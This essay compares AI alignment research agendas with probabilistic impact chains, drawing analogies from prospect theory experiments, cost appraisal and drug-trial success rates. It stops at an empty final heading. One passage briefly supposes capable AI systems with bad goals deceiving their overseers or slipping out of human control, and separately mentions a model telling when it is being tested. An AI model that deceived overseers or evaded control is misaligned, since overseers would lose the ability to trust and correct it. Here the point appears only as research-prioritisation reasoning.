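# Comparing AI alignment agendas by their chains to impact: which steps are shared and which are not

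## Impact chains and the rule for cancelling shared steps

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and above all to keep very capable future systems from acting against human interests. The field has no agreed method, and researchers work within agendas, which are research programmes with their own methods and goals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, lists dozens of them. One is agent foundations, in which researchers look for mathematical definitions of concepts like agency and decision-making that might be useful in plans to align a superintelligence. Another is iterative alignment, in which teams at AI companies routinely adjust a trained language model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Funders and new researchers have to choose between agendas years before anyone can tell which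 ones worked.

An impact chain is the series of events that must all happen for an agenda's research to make deployed AI safer. Agent foundations, for example, achieves this only if theorists find the right definitions, the definitions fit the systems that companies build, some company uses them, and no cheaper rival then drives the safer system out of the market. Each event in the chain is called a link. Charities and aid agencies draw similar diagrams and call them theories of change. Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) report in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change* that the diagrams are spreading even as more people question their value. Unlike most theories of change, an impact chain has a probability for every link, so one can compare two chains by arithmetic.

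Some steps belong to only one agenda's chain, while others appear in every chain. For example, developers have to adopt a method regardless of who invents it. A critic can easily count the difficulty of adoption against a rival's agenda and forget that the same developers would have to adopt the methods from her own.

### The product rule

The probability that a whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its links:

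P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance that a link holds given that all earlier links did. So p1 is the chance that the first link holds, p2 is the chance that the second holds given that the first did, and p3 is the chance that the third holds given that the first two did. With the factors defined this way, the rule is exact even if the links are not independent.

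People go wrong when they multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project has a 0.4 chance of success. Developers adopt its method with probability 0.5 if it succeeds and 0.1 if it fails, because failed methods sometimes look good. The chance that the project succeeds and developers adopt its method is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But someone who estimates the chance of adoption without assuming success gets 0.26, the weighted average over both cases. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.26 gives 0.104, about half the right answer. The steps can be taken in any order, provided each probability is conditional on the steps already counted. Starting from adoption, the probabilities are 0.26 and about 0.77 (the chance that the research succeeded, given that developers adopted its method), and the product is again 0.2.

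### Two invented agendas

Take a theoretical agenda T and an empirical agenda E. All the numbers are made up for the purpose of illustration.

| Link | T | E |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists find a correct formal account | 0.4 | – |
| The account fits the systems that developers build | 0.4 | – |
| Engineers turn the account into a training method | 0.75 | – |
| The method works on today's models | – | 0.8 |
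| The method still works on far more capable models | – | 0.1 |
| *Product of the links above* | *0.12* | *0.08* |
| Developers adopt the method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The safer system survives competition | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *Whole chain* | *0.036* | *0.024* |

Adoption and survival are shared links, meaning that every agenda under comparison needs them. The rest are agenda-specific. T is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as E on the specific links alone (0.12 against 0.08), and it is still 1.5 times as likely once the shared links are in (0.036 against 0.024). To see why, write s for the product of the shared links, and a and b for the products of the specific links of T and E. Then:

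P(T) / P(E) = (a × s) / (b × s) = a / b

P(T) − P(E) = s × (a − b)

The shared factor s cancels in the ratio of the two agendas' chances of success but still multiplies the difference between them. Here s is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so T's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.012. As long as both agendas face the same odds of adoption, we can tell which is likelier to succeed without estimating those odds, but we need the estimate to know how much is at stake in the choice.

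Doctors often use this distinction. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk of a bad outcome by 25%. Over the whole trial, the risk falls from 8% to 6%, so doctors must treat 50 people to prevent one bad outcome. For high-risk patients the figure is 20, and for the typical patient it is 100. The ratio of treated to untreated risk is the same for everyone, but the benefit varies fivefold because the starting risk, which corresponds to s, also varies.

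Statins, which lower cholesterol, behave much like the hypothetical drug. According to *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation*, each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol lowers major vascular events by roughly 20–22%, whether the patient began at high or low risk. That reduction lowers a 20% ten-year risk by about four percentage points and a 5% risk by about one. Trials also found one extra case of type 2 diabetes for every 255 people who took statins for four years. Because such harms do not fall proportionally with vascular risk, they offset more of the benefit for low-risk patients.

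Costs add, whereas probabilities multiply, so a cost common to all options drops out of the difference between them, not out of the ratio as a common probability does. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Asset Management*, generally recommends that engineers comparing road surfaces leave out common costs, since these "will wash out in a straight cost comparison". If one surface costs $2.0 million and another $2.3 million, and both need $3 million of land, the difference is $0.3 million with or without the land. But the percentage difference is 15% without the land and 6% with it. That could matter a good deal to an agency that considers secondary factors, such as costs to road users, only when two options are within 10% of each other. FHWA lets the state or local agency decide whether to include common costs in that percentage, and it offers no guidance on the threshold because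 it sees no purely economic basis for setting one. It is easy to apply the rule for costs to probabilities, or the reverse, by mistake.

### Counting links

T's chain has five links and E's has four, yet T is more likely to succeed. The count could easily be reversed by dividing the same steps differently. E's weakest link, with a probability of 0.1, could be split into three: the method still works when people can no longer check a model's answers, when the model can tell that it is in a test, and when the model helps to design its own successors. If each of these has a conditional probability of about 0.464, their product is still 0.1. E would then have six links to T's five, but its chance of success would remain 0.024. Similarly, T's first two links could be merged into one with a probability of 0.16.

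The length of a chain mostly reflects how finely its author chose to divide it, since no rule fixes where one link ends and the next begins. A long chain may even be a good sign, because someone who has thought hard about how an agenda could fail will write down more links. The number of links is informative if one person divides both chains equally finely and all the links have about the same probability. For example, a chain of five links at 0.7 each has a probability of 0.17, while a chain of three has 0.34. But then the claim that the links are about equally probable needs defending.

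Splitting a link can still change a person's estimate, even though it doesn't change the agenda. An estimator who gives each of E's three new links 0.4 instead of 0.464 will hardly notice the difference, but the product falls from 0.1 to 0.064.

### The next unit of work

A funder with money for one more project should compare the agendas by marginal value, which is how much an extra unit of work raises the probability of the final outcome. If the extra work raises E's weakest link from 0.1 to 0.12, the whole chain gains 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0048. If it raises T's middle link from 0.4 to 0.42, the gain is 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0018. The money is then better spent on E, by a factor of more than two and a half, even though T is more likely to succeed overall.

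The reason is that a gain on one link is multiplied by all the other links in the chain. E's other links multiply to 0.24, so about a quarter of the gain reaches the end of the chain. For a gain on T's middle link, the other links multiply to only 0.09. Within any one chain, a gain of one percentage point helps most on the weakest link.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the same money buys two points in either place. A link may be at 0.1 because nobody knows how to make progress on it. If the work raises E's weak link by less than 0.0075, T is the better buy. T is also better if a unit of work raises any link by the same proportion. At 5%, for example, the whole chain rises by 5% whichever link is improved, a gain of 0.0018 for T and 0.0012 for E. Much of the disagreement about neglected, difficult agendas is probably about which of these assumptions is closer to the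 truth, and we can't determine that from the links' current levels alone.

A new researcher's impact also depends on how many people are already at work. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the marginal researcher should expect to have less impact than the average one, because 500 people seem to have a lot more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The commenter suggests thinking in doublings of total effort, each of which cuts the risk by some fixed percentage. Growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 would then cut the risk about as much as growing from 500 to 1,000 did, so each newcomer would add about half as much. Arb Research puts iterative alignment at more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense". By this reasoning, one more person there should expect to add less than earlier workers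 did, whatever the agenda's chances of success.

### When the shared links can be left out

Cancelling the shared steps and ranking agendas by the remaining ones is valid under three conditions. Each shared step must have the same conditional probability in every chain, success must be equally valuable whichever agenda achieves it, and every option being compared must require the shared steps.

The condition on probabilities is easy to break without noticing, because a link can have the same name in two chains but different probabilities. In T's chain, adoption means adoption given that a theory has succeeded and engineers have built a method from it. In E's chain, it means adoption given that a technique already in use on today's models has continued to work. These probabilities need not be equal, and developers may well prefer whichever method reduces performance less. Suppose the chance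 of adoption is 0.3 for T and 0.7 for E, with survival still at 0.6 for both. The totals become 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0216 for T and 0.08 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0336 for E, which reverses the ranking. Survival still cancels, but adoption now differs between the agendas and has to stay in the calculation. T led by a factor of 1.5 on its own links, so E overtakes it when E's probability of adoption is more than 1.5 times T's. A critic can therefore dispute the ranking by estimating this ratio, without knowing how likely adoption is for either agenda.

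When payoffs are unequal, the shared factor still cancels, but the agenda more likely to succeed may not be the better one, because the comparison depends on probability multiplied by the value of success. If E's success would prevent twice as much harm as T's, then E is ahead on the original numbers, with 0.048 against 0.036. There is good reason to doubt that payoffs are equal across the field. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that the word "alignment" covers at least three separate ideals. One is that a system reliably does the tasks people give it. Another is that it does not create or worsen bad social trends. The third, which they call takeover avoidance, is that a powerful system does not pursue goals contrary to human interests and slip out of human control.

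Jha and colleagues give the example of work that makes language models "hallucinate" less, that is, state fewer falsehoods as fact. A researcher worried about misinformation should welcome this work, but they point out that one worried about takeover may object to it, because it makes the systems more competent, and a more competent system with bad goals is better at deceiving the people who oversee it. On that view, success could do more harm than good unless specific countermeasures come with it, and a high probability of success would then count against the agenda. Better estimates of the links would not remove the disagreement, because it is partly about values and partly about where the danger lies.

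The remaining condition is that none of the available options can change the shared step. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance, in *Relevant costs and benefits*, tells officials who appraise public spending that the relevant costs and benefits are those the decision can affect, and that these vary with the scope of the proposal. A funder choosing only between T and E can take the odds of adoption as given, but not if she could also pay for work on adoption itself, perhaps by making safe methods cheaper to run. If this work raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.52 for both agendas, T would gain 0.00144 and E would gain 0.00096. The total gain would be slightly under 0.0024, because both agendas might succeed. That is more than she would gain by raising T's middle link by two percentage points, but less than she would gain by raising E's weak link by the same amount.

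Suppose next that adoption starts at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Raising E's weak link by two points is now worth only 0.00096, because most of the gain is lost when developers ignore the method. Raising adoption by two points is worth the same as before. Work on adoption therefore goes from half as valuable as work on E to more than twice as valuable, while the comparison between E and T doesn't change. The level of a shared link multiplies the value of research but not the value of work on the link itself, so it doesn't cancel when we compare the two.

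The same applies to deciding how much to spend in total. If adoption and survival each had a probability of 0.1, a two-point improvement in E's weak link would be worth 0.00016, a thirtieth of the original figure. The researchers' salaries would not fall, just as diabetes cases do not fall among low-risk patients on statins. A funder could therefore be right to make no grant, even if they knew for certain that E was the better use of the next one.

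Published rankings of research areas rely on these conditions too, usually without stating them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 on two scales from one to five. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems "and implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 out of 25, and overseeing and monitoring AI agents scored 19.70.

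The survey rates tractability at the margin, so an area can be highly important but not tractable on that budget. Eight areas were rated this way, including eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to find out what a model knows but does not report. The importance question assumes that developers implement the solution, so the score leaves out adoption. This is fair if developers would adopt solutions from all 105 areas equally readily, but the survey did not ask about that. It counted harm as severe if it caused more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so an area that would prevent one such disaster could get the same top score as an area that would prevent human extinction.

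The scores are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and only four rated its tractability. Most of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited had written the papers used as examples of the areas, and they rated the areas they knew. This may help to explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The scores also reflect degrees of agreement rather than probabilities, so an area with a promise of 20 is not twice as likely to reduce harm as one with a promise of 10. The options in the survey mostly need the same later links because its designers deliberately left out governance and policy, so a funder cannot use the ranking to decide between technical research and a campaign to get developers to use that research.

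## Two-stage gambles and dollar values: experiments in ignoring what options share

People often ignore what their options have in common, even when nobody tells them to. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States to choose between hypothetical gambles. Ignoring the shared part gave a ranking that the standard theory of rational choice allows in one set of gambles, but led people to make opposite choices between identical outcomes in another. Comparing alignment agendas only on the steps they don't share takes the same shortcut, so we need to know when it works.

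### The two-stage gamble

The first choice was between an 80% chance of winning 4,000 Israeli pounds and a sure 3,000, which was about what a typical Israeli household took home in a month. Most people (80%) chose the sure 3,000. The second choice was between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

Kahneman and Tversky then described a game with two stages. Players had a 75% chance of going out at the first stage with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second. Before the game began, they had to choose whether the second stage would give them an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000. 78% picked the 3,000. A player who picks the 4,000 wins it with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and a player who picks the 3,000 wins it with probability 0.25. The game therefore has the same odds and prizes as the second choice, but people answered it as if it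 were the first.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, requires the same ranking in all three versions. It gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the person values it, and ranks gambles by their average utility. Write u(x) for the utility of winning x, and set u(0) = 0. A person prefers the sure 3,000 in the first version if

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

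and prefers the 3,000 in the other two versions if

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000)

The second line is the first with both sides multiplied by 0.25, so either both are true or neither is, however cautious the person is. Someone who takes the 3,000 in the first version therefore violates the theory by taking the 4,000 in the second, but not by taking the 3,000 in the two-stage game.

This result assumes the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero. In the two-stage game, p is 0.25 and C is winning nothing. The axiom formally justifies cancelling a shared stage, so a shared link with equal probability in two impact chains can't change which one ranks higher.

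The axiom also requires C to be the same for both options. Suppose that players who pick the 3,000 also get 100 if they go out at the first stage. Without this consolation prize, the 4,000 has the higher average winnings, 800 to 750. The prize adds 0.75 × 100 = 75 to the average for the 3,000, which then leads by 825 to 800. Likewise, a link that two agendas share doesn't cancel if they leave different things behind when it fails. Both may need the same developers to adopt their methods, but if the developers refuse, one might leave a body of theory that other researchers can use, and the other might leave nothing.

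Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch between the first two versions by a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. Going from 100% to 80% feels like a bigger loss than going from 25% to 20% because it gives up certainty, although both are cuts of one fifth. They called the result of the two-stage game an isolation effect, because people ignored what the options shared and focused on how they differed.

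### The cash bonus

In another pair of problems, both options shared a sum of money. One group imagined having just received 1,000 and chose between a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500 more; 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined having received 2,000 and chose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500; 69% took the gamble.

In both problems, the safe option leaves people 1,500 better off, and the gamble leaves them 1,000 or 2,000 better off with equal chances. Anyone who cares only about the final amount should choose the same way in both. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people ignored the bonus because both options in each problem included it, and so saw the first problem as a choice between gains and the second as a choice between losses. People take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

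The independence axiom allows people to ignore a stage that both options have to pass, but not to subtract a fixed sum from every outcome. An extra 1,000 usually matters less to someone who already has 1,000 than to someone who has nothing, so the bonus affects how much the rest of the money is worth to them. The bonus can be ignored only by a person whose utility rises in proportion to money, and that person would be indifferent between the options in both problems.

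For alignment agendas, the bonus corresponds to whatever safety developers have already achieved. Two funders might agree on what an agenda would achieve, but one might see it as an improvement on today's safeguards and the other as falling short of full safety. If people judge agendas as they judge money, the first funder will lean towards dependable work and the second towards long shots. Stating each agenda's final outcome, rather than the change from some starting point, should help avoid this.

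### How well the results hold up

In the original experiments, between 64 and 141 people answered each problem. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated most of the experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the amounts to local incomes. This time 51% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000, so the majority preference of 1979 was gone. But in every country, people were significantly more likely to choose the 3,000 when the same gamble came in two stages. The shift between the two bonus problems also appeared in every country.

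*The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019) reports weaker results from about 1,800 US residents, recruited online to cover a wide range of numerical skill. The table gives the percentage who chose the riskier option in each problem.

| Riskier option | Alternative | Kahneman and Tversky | Millroth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | Sure 3,000 | 20% | 15% |
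| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 44% |
| 80% chance of 4,000, after a 25% first stage | Sure 3,000, after a 25% first stage | 22% | 16% |
| Bonus of 1,000, then a 50% chance of 1,000 more | Bonus of 1,000, then a sure 500 more | 16% | 24% |
| Bonus of 2,000, then a 50% chance of losing 1,000 | Bonus of 2,000, then a sure loss of 500 | 69% | 34% |

Most people in the newer study chose the 3,000 under both descriptions of the gamble, but the share choosing the 4,000 fell from 44% to 16% when the gamble came in two stages. The statistical evidence for that shift was very strong. The majority choice reversed only among the 37 people who answered all four numeracy questions correctly. Less numerate people tended to pick the option with the smaller risk of the worst outcome, which was the same option in both versions.

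The evidence on the bonus is more mixed. Millroth and colleagues found that most people chose the safer option in both problems, with modest evidence of any shift between them. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that numeracy may explain why the two studies differ, since about two-thirds of their own participants had been to university. It therefore seems safe to say that describing a shared stage separately changes many people's choices, but not that most people reverse them.

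### More than one way to divide an option

Kahneman and Tversky noted that people can divide a pair of options into common and distinctive parts in more than one way, and that different divisions can lead to different preferences. For example, someone might choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. They could treat a 25% first stage as common, which leaves an 80% chance of 4,000 against a sure 3,000. Or they could treat a 20% chance of 3,000 as common, which leaves a 20% chance of an extra 1,000 against an extra 5% chance of 3,000. Only the first division includes a certain outcome, which makes the 3,000 tempting.

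The division makes no difference to someone who follows expected utility theory. The second division favours the 4,000 if 0.2 × (u(4,000) − u(3,000)) is greater than 0.05 × u(3,000), which rearranges to the same inequality as before. People go wrong when they judge what is left by feel or leave out part of it.

The same problem can arise with an adoption link. In the earlier example of unequal odds, the chance of adoption was 0.3 for the theoretical agenda T and 0.7 for the empirical agenda E. Both figures might include a shared 0.75 chance that developers are willing to adopt any new safety method. If they are willing, they adopt T's method with probability 0.4 and E's with probability of about 0.93. Cancelling the 0.75 preserves T's 3-to-7 disadvantage, but cancelling the whole link would erase it. An advocate of T who could decide what counts as shared after seeing the numbers would therefore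 have a reason to cancel the whole link. Both sides should agree on what is shared, and on its probability in each chain, before they cancel anything.

### When two estimates are uncertain for the same reason

The gambles had exact probabilities, but nobody knows the probabilities in an impact chain. Honest estimates are wide ranges, and two wide ranges usually overlap a lot. We may still be able to compare two agendas despite this overlap if their ranges are wide for the same reason.

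*Relative Value Functions*, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), illustrates this with the value of small sums of money. Suppose we measure, in minutes of healthy life, the benefit of giving an average person $1. Because incomes vary and it is unclear how money converts to health, the 90% range might run from 0.001 to 100 minutes, and the range for $5 from 0.005 to 500. Someone who saw only these two ranges, treated them as independent, and assumed that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale would conclude that there is a 37% chance that $1 is worth more than $5. That is absurd, because $5 is worth about five times as much as $1, whatever $1 turns out to be worth.

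The general rule for two uncertain quantities A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. Covariance is positive if A tends to be high when B is high, and zero if they are independent. If the estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the difference is more uncertain than either estimate alone. Positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference. If A and B have the same variance, their difference is less uncertain than either one when their correlation is above one half.

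To apply this to the dollars, let A be the logarithm of the value of $5 and B the logarithm of the value of $1, so that A − B is the logarithm of their ratio. If $5 is always worth exactly five times $1, then A is B plus a constant. Var(A), Var(B) and Cov(A, B) are therefore equal, and Var(A − B) is zero, so we know the ratio exactly even without knowing either value. QURI calculates that if the estimates were independent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000.

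The difference in minutes, however, is always four times the value of $1, so it still ranges from 0.004 to 400. Here, shared uncertainty cancels out of the ratio but not the difference, just as a shared link does.

Suppose T and E have the same chance of adoption, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.9. With the other links at their original values, T's chance of success is between 0.0036 and 0.0648, and E's is between 0.0024 and 0.0432. The ranges overlap heavily, yet T is 1.5 times as likely to succeed at every level of adoption. A funder who got each range from a different expert would not learn this.

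Covariance can also be negative. T might do well only if advanced systems follow clean mathematical principles, and E only if they are as messy as today's. Evidence for one agenda would then be evidence against the other, and the comparison would be less certain than if the estimates were independent. The average difference is the same whether covariance is positive or negative, so a funder who backs the agenda with the higher average would make the same choice. But covariance affects how likely that choice is to be wrong, and therefore whether it is worth paying for more evidence first.

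### Estimating ratios directly

QURI proposes that people estimate the ratio between each pair of options instead of giving every option a value in a common unit. Its example compares $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. The ratio of $5 to $1 is between 4.8 and 5, and the ratio of the two risks is between 4.9 and 5. The ratio of a risk to a dollar is extremely uncertain, perhaps anywhere from 10 to 100,000 in magnitude. Listing every value in dollars would keep only one column of the table of ratios and lose the close relationship between the two risks.

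The estimator can fill in the table with a short program that defines each item in terms of another. For example, it might define the larger risk as 4.7 to 5 times the smaller one. The program draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity and reuses the same draws wherever that quantity appears. When it divides one item by another, anything they share cancels in each draw.

One commenter objected that the table is redundant because you can work out the rest from any single row. The reply was that this is true only if the row also includes the correlations between its entries, and lists that use a single unit almost never include them.

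QURI lists many of the proposal's limits. People need programming skills to write these functions and some training to read them, and the software for storing and displaying them was still in development. The method also inherits the problems of cost-benefit analysis. It works only if everyone is clear about what would happen otherwise, and most analyses define value narrowly. If two projects are perfect substitutes, doing both is worth no more than doing one, and a table of pairwise comparisons doesn't capture that. QURI suggests functions that compare whole sets of projects, but concedes that these would be difficult to make precise.

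A single ratio also works badly when a value might be zero or negative. QURI imagines two people who agree on the ratio between two projects to promote lab-grown meat, but one thinks both projects do good and the other thinks both do harm. If alignment researchers disagree this way about work that makes models more capable as well as safer, they could agree on every ratio and still disagree about whether to fund any of it.

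## Drug trials: the same number of steps, very different success rates

The probabilities for T and E were made up, because nobody has measured the real ones. People have measured success rates in drug development. A new drug must pass three phases of trials in people and then a regulator's review, and commercial databases record how thousands of drugs fared at each step. The steps are the same in every field of medicine, but a drug's chance of passing them all varies severalfold between fields.

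### From phase 1 to approval

Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, traditionally in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether it works against a particular disease. Phase 3 tests whether it works in larger groups of patients and how it compares with the alternatives. If the results are good, the company asks the regulator for permission to sell the drug.

Recent figures for each step come from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, where a programme means one drug aimed at one disease. Of the programmes in phase 1, 47.3% moved on to phase 2. The success rate was 28.0% in phase 2 and 55.0% in phase 3, and regulators approved 91.8% of applications. Each rate is conditional on reaching that step, so the product rule applies:

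0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067

About one programme in 15 therefore gets from phase 1 to the market. Earlier analyses of the same database found rates of 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The decline may have stopped, since *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) describes success rates across the industry as holding steady.

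The biggest drop was in phase 1, where the success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies increasingly enrolling patients in phase 1 and looking for early signs that the drug works, so that they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. But the success rates in phases 2 and 3 fell as well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Earlier screening alone would have moved failures from phase 2 to phase 1 and left the overall rate unchanged. Chancellor suggests that companies may also have used up the easier targets, or may be taking more risks on diseases like Alzheimer's, where a success would be worth a lot. If they are taking more of these risks, the falling success rate could be a sign of better choices.

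### Cancer drugs and vaccines

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed 406,038 database entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and October 2015. The records had gaps, so they wrote an algorithm to reconstruct each programme's path. They assumed that a drug with recorded trials in phases 1 and 3 but none in phase 2 had passed phase 2. If a phase ended and nothing followed within a set time (360 days for phase 1, 540 for phase 2 and 900 for phase 3), they assumed that the company had abandoned the programme. They counted the regulator's decision as part of phase 3, so their chain has three links, one fewer than Chancellor's.

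"Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters" found that 13.8% of company-sponsored drug programmes reached approval. The rate was lowest for cancer drugs, at 3.4%, and highest for vaccines against infectious diseases, at 33.4%. Across all fields, 66.4% of programmes passed phase 1 and 59.0% passed phase 3. The paper's table lists 58.3% for phase 2, but this is probably a misprint, because the rates for the separate fields average about 48.6%.

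| Step | Cancer drugs | Vaccines | Vaccines ÷ cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 57.6% | 76.8% | 1.3 |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 32.7% | 58.2% | 1.8 |
| Phase 3 to approval | 35.5% | 85.4% | 2.4 |
| *Product of the steps* | *6.7%* | *38.2%* | *5.7* |
| Overall rate in Wong and colleagues | 3.4% | 33.4% | 9.8 |

The last two rows differ because they count unfinished programmes differently. A drug now in phase 3 counts as a success in the phase 1 and phase 2 rates but is left out of the overall rate. Drugs that fail early reach an outcome sooner than approved drugs, so leaving out unfinished programmes removes too many future successes. This matters more for cancer, where the median time in trials was 13.1 years, against 5.9 to 7.2 years in other fields. The figures imply that about 25% of cancer programmes were still in phase 2 or 3, compared with 17% of vaccine programmes.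 The tenfold gap is therefore probably an overestimate, and a five- or sixfold gap is more believable.

Other ways of counting give smaller gaps. When Wong and colleagues used only the phase transitions they could observe, from 2005 to 2015, the rates were 2.1% for cancer drugs and 11.4% for vaccines. When they counted only each drug's lead indication, the main disease it is meant to treat, the rates were 11.4% for cancer drugs and 31.6% for vaccines. Companies often test one drug against several diseases, and these extra attempts seem to fail especially often in cancer.

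The estimated success rate for vaccines also varies a lot between datasets. In industry data, it was about 16% for 2006–2015 (PharmTech, *Clinical Development Success Rates Examined in New BIO Report*) and 9.7% for 2011–2020 (CPHI Online, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*). Chancellor gives no separate figure for vaccines. His rates run from 4.5% for respiratory drugs and 4.7% for cancer drugs to 19.1% for drugs that treat blood diseases, a fourfold range. So the success rates of chains with the same number of steps differ by a factor of between three and ten, depending on the data and method.

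### The hardest step and the step that differs most

Phase 3 accounts for more of the gap between cancer drugs and vaccines than phase 1 or phase 2. If cancer drugs passed phase 3 as often as vaccines do, the product of their success rates in the three phases would rise from 6.7% to 16.1%. Matching the vaccines' rate in phase 2 instead would raise it to 11.9%, and in phase 1 to 8.9%.

Yet phase 2 is the hardest step for both. It separates them less because vaccines also do relatively badly there. The step that best explains why one chain is likelier to succeed than another is the one with the largest ratio between their success rates, which may not be the weakest step in either. Likewise, finding an alignment agenda's weakest step does not by itself give a reason to prefer a rival, which could be just as weak at that step.

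The regulator's review nearly cancels out when comparing success rates between most fields, because regulators approve about 92% of applications on average. Even if they approved 80% of applications in one field and all of them in another, this step would change the ratio of the two fields' success rates by a factor of only 1.25.

Some large differences appear within a single field. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body, such as a mutation in a tumour, and researchers can use one to select the patients most likely to respond to a drug. Wong and colleagues estimated that 10.7% of cancer programmes succeed with this kind of selection and 1.6% without it. But very few programmes used biomarkers in every phase, so the 10.7% comes from multiplying success rates for each phase that were measured on largely different sets of drugs. The product rule requires a phase 3 rate for drugs that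 also used biomarkers in phases 1 and 2. The rate used was not limited to those drugs, and it rests on only 77 cases. The true advantage could be quite a bit smaller or larger than sevenfold.

Wong and colleagues also found that success rates in different fields tended to rise and fall together, which they took as a sign of a common cause affecting the whole industry. Across all fields, the rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered. If the common cause affects every field equally, it works like a shared step in the chain: each field produces fewer drugs, but the ranking of the fields stays the same.

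*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts the success rate at 4.1% for cancer drugs and 15.5% for infection drugs. It estimates that developing one cancer drug costs about $85 million and one infection drug about $109 million, but that including the cost of failures raises these figures to $596 million and $251 million.

### Genetic evidence about the target

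Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target. If people with a certain variant of the gene for that protein are more likely to get a disease, this suggests that the protein helps cause the disease and that a drug acting on the protein might treat it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested how well such evidence predicts which drugs succeed.

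They took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from a database of drug programmes, and matched them with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A pair counted as having genetic support if the gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, and 2,166 pairs qualified. They then calculated the relative success of the pairs that had reached phase 1:

relative success = (share of supported pairs that reach the market) / (share of unsupported pairs that reach the market)

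Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as pairs without it. If 5% of unsupported pairs reached the market, 13% of supported ones would. The relative success for the whole chain is the product of the relative success at each phase, so we can see where the advantage comes from. In most fields it was largest in phases 2 and 3 and smallest in phase 1. This makes sense because the genetic evidence concerns whether the target matters to the disease, while phase 1 mostly tests safety.

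Programmes go through the same phases with or without genetic support, so counting phases would not reveal this difference. The advantage also depended on how good the genetic evidence was. It rose to 3.7 for evidence from a catalogue of Mendelian diseases, which are caused by variants in a single gene. For evidence from surveys of common variants across the whole genome, it grew with the researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. The size of the variant's effect on the disease made no significant difference.

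The 2.6 has a serious weakness as a guide to choosing targets. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so the figure mainly describes drugs that companies had chosen for other reasons. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this problem about earlier studies and cautions that the benefit of picking targets by their genetics remains unclear. Some evidence suggests the benefit is real. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for Mendelian diseases.

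The figure also applies only to drugs that have already reached trials. Minikel and colleagues looked at type 2 diabetes, where 19 genes cause Mendelian forms of the disease or related syndromes, and marketed drugs target four of these. Surveys of common variants have linked another 862 genes to the disease, but marketed drugs target only three of those. Most genetic leads have therefore not produced a drug, even though drugs in trials do better when they have genetic support. An estimate of how much evidence helps at one point in a chain doesn't necessarily apply at an earlier point.

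### Applying this to alignment agendas

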